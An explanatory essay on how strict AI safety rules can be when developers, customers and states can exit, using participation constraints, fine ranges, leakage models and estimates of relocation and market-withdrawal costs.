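# Setting AI safety rules when developers and states can leave: how strict can they be?

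## What it means to govern actors who can leave

AI safety rules are requirements meant to reduce the harm artificial intelligence could do, such as a duty to test a model before release or to report serious incidents. Governments write many of these rules, but developers also make voluntary commitments and states sign agreements with one another. Most actors covered by these rules can avoid them without breaking them. For example, a company can keep a product off a market, a customer can switch to another supplier, and a state can decline to sign. How much a rule can require therefore depends partly on what these actors would do instead of complying.

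In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models. The reasoning, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a law passed by Britain alone could restrict British access to their products. Reynolds told the BBC that such a law is "not something any one country could pass". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the interview followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and the intelligence service MI6.

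Suppose that Parliament passed the law anyway, and a developer had a new model ready for sale. The company could comply by giving the outside testers access, waiting for their results and fixing what they found. It could cheat, for instance by showing the testers a more cautious version than the one it sells. Or it could leave. If the law covered only companies based in Britain, a British developer could move abroad and keep serving the same customers. If it covered every model sold in Britain, moving would not help, and the company would have to withhold the model from British customers to escape the law, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.

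American company law shows how much it matters whether a rule applies where a firm is incorporated or where it operates. A firm can incorporate in one US state and do business in others, so states have rarely managed to constrain companies through law that follows the place of incorporation. States routinely constrain companies through environmental and employment law, which applies where the firm operates.

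### Rules, exits and leakage

A rule is any requirement that its makers expect actors to meet, whether in a statute, a regulator's order, a company's own pledge or a treaty. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks (developers' written plans for managing severe risks) and incident reporting.

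A rule's strictness, or how much it demands, can be measured by the risk it removes or by the burden of complying with it. A rule can be high on one measure and low on the other. A long reporting form may take up months of staff time and prevent nothing, while a fairly cheap security fix could stop a thief from copying a dangerous model. Actors decide whether to leave based on their own burden, while the public gets the reduction in risk. Some requirements are high on both measures. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. A power to block a model could burden its developer far more than a duty to publish a plan for it.

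An actor's outside option is the best it can do by staying outside the rule, after the costs of leaving. For a foreign developer facing the British law, that is roughly the value of its business everywhere else, minus whatever it loses by withdrawing from Britain. The participation constraint requires that complying be worth at least as much to the actor as its outside option, because otherwise the actor will leave.

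A developer that stays may still cheat. The incentive constraint requires that an actor who stays gain more from obeying than from cheating in secret. A rule can satisfy this constraint but fail the condition for staying, or vice versa. A company that would never give up British customers might deceive testers who couldn't tell one version of a model from another. A scrupulous company might leave because testing delayed every release by months. Closer inspection makes cheating harder, but it can also drive actors out by making it more burdensome to stay.

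Exit is any move that puts an actor beyond a rule: relocating, withdrawing a product, changing supplier, refusing to sign, or restructuring to fall outside its scope. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a laxer rule or none. Leakage is the share of the activity or harm that a rule reduces within its scope but that reappears outside it. If a testing law prevented ten dangerous uses of AI in Britain and four of them then took place elsewhere, leakage would be 40 per cent. Exit does not always cause leakage, because a developer's former customers may go without a replacement when it withdraws. Harm can also move without any developer leaving, if customers switch to an untested model.

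### Developers, customers and states

A developer can leave by moving its headquarters, staff or computing to another jurisdiction, or by withholding or delaying a product in the market with the rule. It can also stay and avoid the rule by changing what it does. A rule that covers only models above a certain size gives developers a reason to build just below that size, or to split one business into several smaller ones. A rule that applies when a model is released does not cover models used only inside the company.

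Customers can leave by switching to a foreign service or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. They may do so without objecting to the rule or even knowing about it, just because the regulated product has become more expensive, slower or less useful than another. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes cheaper Chinese open-weight models eroding the commercial advantage of the big American developers, so some customers are already switching on price alone.

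States can refuse to sign an agreement, or sign and later withdraw. In July 2021, 130 countries backed a plan for a global minimum corporate tax rate, meant to stop governments from undercutting one another. In January 2025, the United States pulled out. Unlike companies, states also make rules, so a state that stays out of an agreement can host developers who dislike it. Those developers can then sell to customers in the countries that signed. A regulator that deals only with developers in its own jurisdiction may find that their customers have switched to developers abroad.

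### Where the idea comes from

The participation constraint, also called individual rationality, comes from contract theory and mechanism design, the branches of economics that study how to write contracts and design institutions for people with their own interests and private knowledge. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's economics prize, defines it as the requirement that taking part should leave no one worse off. Leonid Hurwicz, one of the prizewinners, studied it alongside incentive compatibility, the condition that each participant does best by reporting private information truthfully, whatever the others do. In 1972 he proved that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism can satisfy both conditions and also guarantee a fully efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one person without hurting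 another.

A sale between two people shows where the loss comes from. The seller and the buyer each value an object at between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Sellers gain by asking for more than the object is worth to them, and buyers by offering less. In the equilibrium that the Academy works through, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. As a result, seven in every sixteen sales that would benefit both sides fail, though these are the sales with the smallest gains. No other mechanism produces larger gains on average while both sides remain free to walk away.

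Public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, fare worse, and a reduction in catastrophic risk is one of them. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet devised a scheme that funds public goods efficiently, but some people would rather stay out once they know their own interests, so it works only if participation is mandatory. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite later showed that when participation is voluntary and a project needs everyone's consent, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project would make them jointly better off. The Academy suggests that this may be why English villages drained their marshes and enclosed their fields much earlier than French ones, which required unanimity. The theorem concerns large groups, so it may overstate the difficulty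 for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies and states matter most.

In the early 1980s, the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson modelled a regulator who does not know a monopolist's true costs but must leave the firm enough profit to stay in the market. An AI regulator knows neither what testing would cost a developer nor what the developer would gain by leaving, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate both.

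The timing of an actor's decision also matters. A company might accept a rule before it knows whether it will lead or trail its rivals, regret it after learning its own position, and regret it more after learning theirs. Theorists call the conditions for taking part at these three stages the ex ante, interim and ex post participation constraints. The ex post constraint is the hardest to satisfy, but a pledge that a company can drop at any time has to be worth keeping at all three stages.

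The word "exit" in this sense comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that people unhappy with a firm or organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain in the hope of improving matters (voice). Loyalty keeps some of them from leaving. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) applied exit and voice to governments and the owners of wealth. Montesquieu had welcomed the bill of exchange, a paper claim that merchants could send abroad, because it meant rulers could no longer seize trading wealth at will. Adam Smith observed that land cannot move, whereas the owner of capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and would abandon a country that taxed capital too intrusively.

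By the 1970s Hirschman saw the same mobility as a menace. Owners of capital could use the threat of leaving to block fair taxes and social reforms as easily as to restrain a tyrant. The threat was weaker in the largest countries, where owners felt they had nowhere else to go. There Hirschman expected them to turn to voice, campaigning to influence opinion and policy, and to make some concessions to reform. An AI developer owns both movable and fixed property. It can copy a trained model across a border, but its data centres stay where they are.

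Developers' recent conduct in the United States fits Hirschman's expectation, though the evidence is only a few cases. Anthropic used voice to ask California's governor for a stronger rule. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules back* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by June 2026 AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation were complaining that his administration's improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Voice can also be self-interested. Stokel-Walker raises the possibility that safety legislation is a convenient way to control the market at a time when American developers are losing business to cheaper rivals. A developer may ask for strict rules partly because they would keep its customers from switching to rivals.

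### Races to the bottom and to the top

When companies can choose between jurisdictions, governments may compete to attract them. In a race to the bottom, each government lowers its standards to win or keep business, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they wanted. Competition pushes governments towards better rules in a race to the top, because companies, investors and residents prefer well-run places. Both ideas grew out of American company law. New Jersey attracted corporations in the 1890s with low fees and a permissive charter law, and Delaware copied it and eventually won most of the large public companies. William Cary, a law professor, argued in 1974 that this competition had stripped shareholders of protection against managers. Ralph Winter replied that it led states to offer the law shareholders wanted.

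Even defenders of competition between states usually add that a state must not be able to push the harms of its choices onto others. Air pollution breaks that condition, because a state that relaxes its limits gets the factory while its neighbours share the smoke. An AI system that helps someone attack computer networks breaks it too. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) separates two justifications for central rules, the race to the bottom and harm that crosses borders, and disputes the claim that competition for industry produces a race. A country that can export the harm from AI has a reason to be lax even if no developer would ever move there, so preventing relocation would not solve the problem.

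The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls the race to the bottom a myth. He argues that the theory assumes that governments heed investors and ignore voters, that rules cost enough to make moving worthwhile, and that no state has a market large enough to give it bargaining power. Each assumption could hold for some AI rules and fail for others. States can also compete without changing their laws. Davies and Vadlamannati found that developing countries competed on labour standards by weakening enforcement rather than the laws themselves. A government afraid of losing an AI developer could similarly keep its testing law but send few testers.

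### Four views of how far exit limits a rule

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, points out that governments, like companies, act strategically, using AI rules to advance national interests, and that both must weigh arbitrage against fragmentation, the burden of different rules in every country. This trade-off may lead like-minded countries to form clubs with common rules, though clashing interests push countries towards isolation.

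People who accept all of this still disagree about how strict a rule can be. Some, including Reynolds, think exit forces rules to be modest, because if developers can withhold their best models, a country with strict rules gets neither the models nor the safety. Others answer that a large market can set strict rules because firms will not give up its customers and may adopt its standards elsewhere, a pattern known as the Brussels or California effect.

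Others think governments can change the outside option. On this view, how strict a rule can be depends on who controls the alternatives, such as chips, rival suppliers and the places a developer could move to. Some rules may be worth imposing even if actors leave, because a country is safer without a dangerous product or because little of the harm reappears abroad.

These positions rest on different facts, which a regulator can consider in order. The first step is to find the strictest rule that actors would accept, using a simple formal model. The model needs estimates of what each way of leaving is worth to them, and those estimates also help the regulator tell a real threat to leave from a bluff. The regulator then estimates how much harm would move beyond the rule's reach. After that, the regulator can choose what to require and of whom, and look for ways to make leaving less attractive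 or staying more valuable. The same reasoning also applies to voluntary commitments that lapse when rivals do not follow, to a country that tries to slow AI development on its own, and to agreements between states that can refuse or withdraw.

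## Working out the strictest rule that actors will accept

How strict a rule a developer will accept depends on how much more it gets by staying than by leaving. Suppose that staying under the British testing law is worth 10 to a developer before it pays for any testing, and that leaving is worth 6, minus a moving cost of 1. These numbers are illustrative, and the unit could be a hundred million pounds. If complying costs 3, the developer gets 7 by staying and 5 by leaving, so it stays. If complying costs 5, it gets 5 either way, and if complying costs more than 5, it leaves.

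Let V be the value of staying before any compliance, c the cost of complying, W the value of leaving and m the cost of moving. The participation constraint is then

V − c ≥ W − m

so the costliest rule the developer will accept is V − W + m, which here is 10 − 6 + 1 = 5. Under a rule costing 3 it has slack of 2, the further cost it would bear before leaving became the better choice.

A developer's size is a poor guide to this limit. A developer that earns 100 at home and could earn 98 abroad will accept a rule that costs it at most 3, given the same moving cost. One that earns only 10 at home but has no prospects abroad will accept a rule that costs it up to 10, because its only alternative is to close down. The limit restricts only the developer's total cost, so a regulator who has reached it can still gain by replacing a wasteful requirement with a useful one that costs no more.

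### The range of fines that work

To add cheating to the model, take the rule that costs 3 and suppose, again for illustration, that inspectors catch a cheat with probability 0.5. They also make mistakes, and fine an honest developer with probability 0.05. Mistakes like these are hard to avoid in AI testing, because a sound model can do badly on one sample of questions and well on the next. If the fine is F, the developer can expect:

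- 10 − 3 − 0.05F if it obeys
- 10 − 0.5F if it cheats
- 5 if it leaves

Obeying beats cheating when 0.45F is at least 3, so the incentive constraint requires a fine F of at least about 6.7. Obeying beats leaving when 7 − 0.05F is at least 5, so the fine can't exceed 40. The developer will stay and obey under any fine between about 6.7 and 40.

Now suppose that inspectors catch only one cheat in ten. The lower bound rises to 60 while the upper bound stays at 40, so no fine makes the developer obey. At a fine of 40, the developer gets 6 by cheating and 5 by obeying. At 50, it gets 5 by cheating and 4.5 by obeying. It cheats in both cases, and above 50 it leaves.

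A fine deters cheating only to the extent that it falls on cheats more often than on honest developers. With a detection rate of 0.5, each unit of fine makes cheating 0.45 less attractive and costs an honest developer 0.05. A fine large enough to offset the 3 that a cheat saves therefore costs an honest developer about 0.33, which is within its slack of 2. With a detection rate of 0.1, each unit of fine makes cheating only 0.05 less attractive and still costs an honest developer 0.05. A fine that offsets the same 3 then costs an honest developer 3, which exceeds its slack, so it leaves.

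If p is the chance of catching a cheat and e the chance of wrongly fining an honest developer, the fine must be at least c/(p − e) and at most (V − W + m − c)/e. Some fine satisfies both conditions only if

c ≤ (V − W + m)(1 − e/p).

So inspection errors lower the strictest enforceable rule in proportion to e/p, the ratio of the wrongful-fine rate to the detection rate. With detection at 0.5, the developer's limit falls from 5 to 4.5, and with detection at 0.1 it falls to 2.5. A rule costing 3 needs detection of at least 0.125 unless wrongful fines become rarer. Halving their rate to 0.025 would make the rule enforceable with fines from 40 to 80, even with detection at 0.1. Better inspection may itself burden the developer, but if raising detection from 0.1 to 0.5 cost it an extra 1, fines from 6.7 to 20 would still enforce the rule.

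A government can make up for a low chance of detection by raising fines, but only until the fine reaches the level at which honest developers leave. The usual theory of fines has no such ceiling. In the version on the legal reference site FindLaw, the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a harm of $1,000 with a one-in-four chance of detection calls for a fine of $4,000. Jeremy Bentham had noted the basic formula by 1789. By this reasoning, a government can employ fewer inspectors if it raises fines. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models AI companies under inspection, similarly concludes that a low detection rate requires a stronger punishment.

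*Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021) adds exit, enforcement errors and differences between firms to the standard theory. An early draft, *Selective Incentives*, gives an example in which a regulator judges firms correctly three times in four. The regulated activity is worth 1.5 to some firms and 0.5 to others, and the cost of complying is spread evenly from 0 to 1 within each group. When the penalty is 1, half of the high-benefit firms comply and the other half cheat, while a quarter of the low-benefit firms comply and the rest stay out. Doubling the penalty makes every high-benefit firm comply but drives out every low-benefit firm. If 20 firms in 100 are high-benefit, the number complying falls from 30 to 20. It falls whenever less than a third of firms are high-benefit. The effect is large because the regulator errs one time in four, and a more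 accurate regulator would drive out fewer compliant firms.

In *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement*, Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov later studied schemes that also reward good records. They found that the probability and size of sanctions may be complements, in which case a regulator who wants to use bigger fines should also inspect more. The standard theory treats them as substitutes.

A stricter rule also needs stronger enforcement, because it costs more to follow and so tempts more firms to cheat. The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised agencies with too few inspectors to set a laxer standard than they would if everyone complied. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that this advice depends on whether the penalty grows with the size of the violation. Under a flat fine, a developer that can't afford the full set of safety tests has no reason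 to run half of them. If the fine grows with the number of tests skipped, the developer still gains by running each test it can afford, so a strict standard does less damage.

### Rules that no penalty can enforce

Some requirements fail no matter how well the regulator sets the penalty. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator who sees only test results can keep out every provider that breaks a rule while retaining every provider that meets it. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence that ties its earnings to its test results. The licences work if providers that meet the rule expect to earn more than the fee and providers that break it do not.

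Singh and colleagues proved that a suitable set of licences exists if and only if the failing distributions of test results form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random blend of failing models must also fail. Checklists often break this condition. Suppose a rule allows a model to give dangerous answers to at most 10 per cent of hacking questions and at most 10 per cent of biology questions. One model gives dangerous answers to none of the hacking questions and 16 per cent of the biology questions, another does the reverse, and both fail. A provider that sends each question to one of the two at random averages 8 per cent on both topics and passes, though neither model has improved. The regulator could prevent this by treating such blends as failures, but it would then exclude some providers that meet both limits without blending failing models.

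This result concerns perfect sorting, but a regulator may accept less. *Compromising Accuracy to Encourage Regulatory Participation* (Baker and Malani, 2022) shows that when a regulator in a voluntary scheme sometimes passes firms that should fail, more of those firms come forward for inspection, and the regulator catches some of them. Customers trust a pass less, but the public can still be better off overall if finding the bad firms matters most.

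### Harm avoided when developers differ

A regulator usually faces several developers with different limits. Let strictness s run from 0 (no rule) to 1, and suppose that a rule of strictness s cuts the harm from each developer that stays by a share s. Suppose also that the developers' limits are spread evenly, so that the same rule drives out a share s of them. If those that leave go on causing as much harm as before, the rule avoids harm only among the remaining 1 − s, and the total avoided is

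s(1 − s).

This rises to 0.25 at s = 0.5 and then falls. At s = 1, the rule would remove all harm caused by anyone who stayed, but everyone would leave.

A developer that leaves may also become more harmful, for example by dropping precautions it took at home. If each leaver's harm grows by a share k, the total harm avoided is s(1 − s) − ks, and the best strictness falls to (1 − k)/2. When k is 1, meaning that leaving doubles a developer's harm, even a mild rule does more harm than good.

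The answer reverses if the harm is local and ends when the developer leaves. A hiring tool that discriminates against applicants in Britain stops harming them once its developer withdraws it, provided that employers don't replace it with something as bad. The rule then removes a share s of the harm from the 1 − s of developers who stay, and all of it from the s who leave. The total removed is s(1 − s) + s, or 2s − s², which rises until s = 1, so on this measure the strictest rule is best.

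| Strictness (illustrative) | Harm follows leavers unchanged | Leavers become 20% more harmful | Harm ends when developers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |

In all three cases, the best strictness is 1 − f/2, where f is the ratio of the harm a developer causes after leaving to the harm it caused before, counting only harm to the people the rule protects. Whether a developer keeps harming those people after it leaves therefore matters as much as whether it leaves. A regulator that knew exactly which developers would leave could still choose the wrong rule by misjudging f.

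A rule can have high leakage without being too strict. If leavers cause as much harm outside the jurisdiction as they did inside it, a strictness of 0.5 avoids the most harm in total. At that level, harm inside falls by 0.75 and harm outside rises by 0.5, so leakage is two-thirds.

The curves include only harm, but Reynolds also worries about losing the products. Suppose the country loses benefits worth b each time a developer leaves, measured on the same scale as the harm. The best strictness becomes 1 − (f + b)/2. If b is 0.6, the best strictness is 0.7 when the harm ends with the developer's departure (f = 0) and only 0.2 when all of it continues (f = 1). Reynolds's case for modest rules is strongest when a country would lose a valuable product and remain exposed to its dangers.

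An even spread of limits is a simplification, because frontier AI has too few developers to produce a smooth curve. For example, three developers might each cause one unit of harm, which follows them if they move abroad. They will leave when strictness exceeds 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. A rule at 0.3 keeps all three and avoids 0.9 units of harm. A rule at 0.6 loses one developer and avoids 1.2 units, and a rule at 0.9 loses two and avoids 0.9. The regulator does best with the rule at 0.6, which lets the least tolerant developer leave. But if that developer caused three units of harm, the rule at 0.3 would be better, because it would avoid 1.5 units while the rule at 0.6 would still avoid only 1.2.

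### Outside options that vary and that regulators cannot see

That example assumed the regulator knew each developer's limit, but in practice developers keep their limits private. Suppose one developer will bear a cost of 5 and another a cost of 2, and each unit of cost removes one unit of harm. A regulator who could tell them apart would set a rule of 5 for the first and 2 for the second, removing 7 units. If the regulator can't tell them apart and asks for their limits, both will say 2. A common rule of 2 keeps both developers and removes 4 units. A common rule of 5 drives one away and removes 5 units, assuming the developer that leaves goes on causing the same harm elsewhere. In that case the rule of 5 is better, but it still removes 2 units fewer than the regulator could with full knowledge. Under the rule of 2, the more tolerant developer avoids 3 units of cost it would have accepted,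 a gain economists call an information rent.

Competition between governments can increase such rents. Hernández-Murillo (2014), in *Interjurisdictional Competition with Adverse Selection*, modelled two local governments competing for firms when only the firms knew how mobile they were. In the model, the firms earned higher rents than they would have if the governments had cooperated.

The textbook treatment of these problems assumes that actors differ in private ways but all have the same outside option. A more general theory lets the outside option depend on the actor's private type. Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, trace this theory to Lewis and Sappington in 1989 and describe it as culminating in Jullien's analysis. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, found that the actors who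 gain nothing over their outside option, or who are excluded altogether, may be those in the middle of the range of types.

In an AI market, a mid-sized developer could easily be the first to leave. Suppose that a small developer earns 6 at home and could earn 1 by moving abroad, a mid-sized one could earn 10 or 7, and a large one 20 or 12. The most a rule can cost them before they do better by moving is then 5, 3 and 8. The small developer has few prospects abroad and the large one has too many customers at home to give up, so the mid-sized developer has the lowest limit. A government that consulted only the market leader and a few start-ups would set a rule too strict to keep the mid-sized developer.

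When some developers would do better abroad than others, exaggerating compliance costs can weaken a developer's threat to leave. If skilled developers both comply cheaply and move easily, claiming high costs suggests that a developer would also struggle abroad. A regulator can look for developers that claim both high compliance costs and an easy move.

Private information can even justify a stricter rule. Ahlvik and Liski (2019), in *Think global, act local! A mechanism for global commons and mobile firms*, modelled a common objection to carbon prices, that firms will move and pollute elsewhere (the travelling-harm case). They found that when only the firms know their costs of cutting emissions and of moving, the threat of relocation calls for stricter local regulation.

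Their reasoning depends on which firms are worth keeping. If a government pays firms 4 for each unit of pollution they cut, a firm that can cut a unit for 1 gains 3 by staying, while a firm whose cost is 6 cuts nothing and gains nothing. Raising the payment to 5 gives the first firm more reason to stay and changes nothing for the second. If the second firm moves away, the climate is no worse off, since that firm would have polluted just as much at home. For the main industries in the European Union's carbon market, Ahlvik and Liski calculated that the best local carbon prices were 21 to 31 per cent higher than they would be if firms could not move.

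This result depends on the government's tools. Ahlvik and Liski note that a government that can only tax emissions has to lower the tax to keep mobile firms, whereas one that can only subsidize emissions cuts can raise the subsidy. A bare duty to test AI models works more like the tax, because developers pay for the tests and get nothing back. The result also depends on which firms are mobile. If the firms that can cut pollution cheaply are also the least likely to move, the emissions price should be almost what it would be without relocation, but the evidence on European and American industry is mixed. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers. Still, the argument gives reason to doubt the common assumption that a threat to leave always weakens the rule.

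### Rules that must stay worth accepting every year

A developer can leave in any year that a law is in force. Suppose that staying is worth 10 a year before compliance costs, while leaving is worth 5 this year and 8 next year because foreign markets are growing. A developer that looked at each year separately would accept a rule costing 3 a year now but leave next year. To keep the developer from leaving in either year, a fixed rule could cost no more than 2 a year.

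Economists study such arrangements as problems of limited commitment. Nobody can bind themselves to stay, so the agreement has to remain worthwhile for everyone at every date. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, examined a firm and a worker who could each leave without cost and trade at a fluctuating market wage. Their survey, *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (2007), gives the general condition. At each date, whatever has happened so far, each side's expected value from continuing must be at least the value of its outside option minus its cost of quitting. A party may therefore put up with a bad year if it expects enough from later ones.

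Thomas and Worrall found that the best contract of this kind changes the wage as little as possible. In each state of the market, there is a range of wages at which both sides will stay in the contract. The wage stays the same while it is within that range, and otherwise moves to the nearest end of it. If the wage is 10 and the range shifts from 8–12 to 11–14, the wage rises to 11. It stays at 11 when the range returns to 8–12.

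A safety rule following the same principle would stay fixed until a developer was about to leave, then loosen only enough to keep the developer. It would stay relaxed after the threat had passed, until the government was no longer willing to tolerate it. A government that relaxed its rule every time foreign markets improved would concede more than it needed to. The parallel is imperfect, however. Wages in the model are sticky because workers dislike risk, and developers may care less about keeping compliance costs steady.

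Governments can break their side of a bargain too. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites counts showing that at least 1,535 firms had to give up investments in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. Richer countries also changed the terms. Britain, for example, raised its basic North Sea tax rate from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982. A developer that builds data centres in a country runs a similar risk, because the government can tighten the rules after they are built. If the developer expects a harsher rule later, it may not invest even if the current rule is acceptable.

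In Thomas and Worrall's model, a country can seize everything a foreign company produces, and the company can refuse to invest again. Under the best agreement, investment starts too low and builds up. The country gets most of its share later, which gives it a reason to keep its word until then. An AI regulator could similarly publish a schedule of requirements that start light and tighten in stated steps. Developers would know the terms when they built, and the regulator would lose the later, more valuable steps if it broke the schedule early.

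Courts cannot enforce some safety work, such as how seriously a developer looks for flaws in its own model, because it is too hard to describe. An agreement to do such work has to benefit both sides to last. According to *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 2023), the agreement can hold only if the two sides' joint future gain from continuing, discounted to the present, is at least the cost of performing now. Suppose the developer and the government together gain 1 a year more than they could apart, and careful work costs 3. If they value each year at 90 per cent of the one before, the future gains are worth 9 and the agreement can hold. At 75 per cent the gains are worth exactly 3, which is just enough. At 60 per cent they are worth 1.5, and the agreement cannot hold.

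A developer that expects the next two years to settle who wins the AI race will care little about having good relations with a regulator in ten years. The same rule could therefore hold in a calm market and fail in a frantic one, even if the fine and the cost of moving stay the same. MacLeod and Malcomson recount that MacLeod, studying how worker-run firms survive when members can leave (Hirschman's problem of exit), found that successful cooperatives typically make leaving costly.

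### Motives other than profit, and payoffs that depend on rivals

The model assumes that each developer considers only its own profit and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) keeps profit as the only motive but drops some of the other assumptions. In that paper, one company sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, and both the provider and its customers can pay to make the model safer. The customers bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little.

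A minimum safety level raises investment in this market, but a very strict one can reduce the provider's profits so much that it leaves. Up to a point, a stricter rule for the provider can increase the combined profit of the provider and its customers, even though the provider earns less. The customers could then afford to pay the provider to stay, so a government that heard only from the provider would underestimate how strict the rule could be. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies most directly to ordinary failures such as bad advice from a chatbot.

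Rivals' decisions also change the value of staying. If one developer withdraws from Britain, its customers may turn to those that remain, and the value of staying might rise from 10 to 12 for each of them. They would then accept a stricter rule, and fewer would leave than in the simple model. The opposite could happen if developers rely on the same engineers and suppliers, and the first departure makes Britain less useful to the rest.

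Other motives can raise or lower the limit. A developer that would have spent 2 on testing anyway loses only 1 under a rule costing 3. Founders may want to stay near their families or feel loyalty in Hirschman's sense, and either would add to V. A company that believes it must reach powerful AI before a less careful rival may consider a three-month delay far worse than the lost sales, and leave even if the rule's financial cost appears small. A regulator can add a term for each motive, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how well it guesses what the people in charge care about.

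## Estimating what each way out is worth

In the formula for the strictest acceptable rule, V − W + m is what a developer loses by leaving. Most developers have several ways to leave, and the one with the smallest loss limits how strict the rule can be, so a regulator needs a rough estimate of the loss for each.

### Moving abroad

A developer can change where it is incorporated, where its staff work or where it trains its models. Reincorporating costs little more than legal fees and tax, but it only lets the developer escape rules that depend on where it is incorporated. Moving the research is much harder, because few places have enough chips, power, engineers and capital.

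Chips are the easiest of these to count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, and the remaining 18 per cent to all other countries, including Britain. A developer leaving America would have to compete for that 18 per cent or move to China. Mahmood testified to Congress in April 2026 that China's frontier AI was about seven months behind America's. A developer leaving Britain for America would be moving to the country where most of the computing capacity has gone.

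Existing data centres do less to keep a developer in a country than their size suggests. Bogaart and colleagues also report that quarterly additions of AI computing have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that rate for two years, it would reach about six times today's level, and roughly five-sixths of that total would be capacity that has not been built yet. A developer can keep its present data centres and put the next ones in another country, so it may leave gradually rather than on a particular day.

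New data centres need electricity and money. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) rates hardware as America's clearest advantage over China and energy as China's growing one. It says China has many skilled engineers, but calls the American lead in capital overwhelming. It estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. JPMorganChase's ratings are its analysts' judgements, but they suggest that a developer leaving America would struggle to find everything it needs in one other country. American export controls also restrict where companies can install advanced chips.

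A regulator could estimate how many researchers would refuse to move and how long the rest would need to get back to full speed. The lost time may cost the developer more than the move itself. If the best downloadable models are only four to seven months behind, and a leading developer's research stopped for half a year, its customers could download a model about as good as its own.

A developer depends on access to the places where it sells, wherever its offices are. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the 2025 revenue of Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, at $105 million. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion. The periods differ, and Z.ai gives many of its models away, but the contrast shows that a good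 model may earn little without an established base of paying customers.

### Withholding a product from one market

A developer that withholds a product loses the profit it would have made in that market and saves the cost of complying there. Published profits are a bad guide to the lost profit, because a company that reports an overall loss due to heavy research spending may still make money on each additional customer. The regulator should therefore estimate the lost profit by taking the developer's revenue in the market and subtracting only the costs it would avoid by leaving, mainly computing and customer support. The developer may also lose business elsewhere if multinational customers want one supplier for every office.

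The same figure shows how large a fine can be before a developer would do better to leave. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and keeps 40 per cent of that after the cost of serving customers. Its yearly profit from the EU is then 8 per cent of worldwide turnover, and a 3 per cent fine would equal about four and a half months of that profit. A developer with only a twentieth of its revenue in the EU would make a profit there of 2 per cent of turnover, and would do better to leave if it expected a 3 per cent fine every year.

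A milder way out is to delay. The developer releases first in other markets and loses a few months of sales, plus any customers who sign with a rival in the meantime.

### Falling outside a rule's scope

A developer can avoid a rule by staying below its size threshold, without moving its offices or giving up customers. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each used between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴. It estimates about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 but labels that figure speculative.

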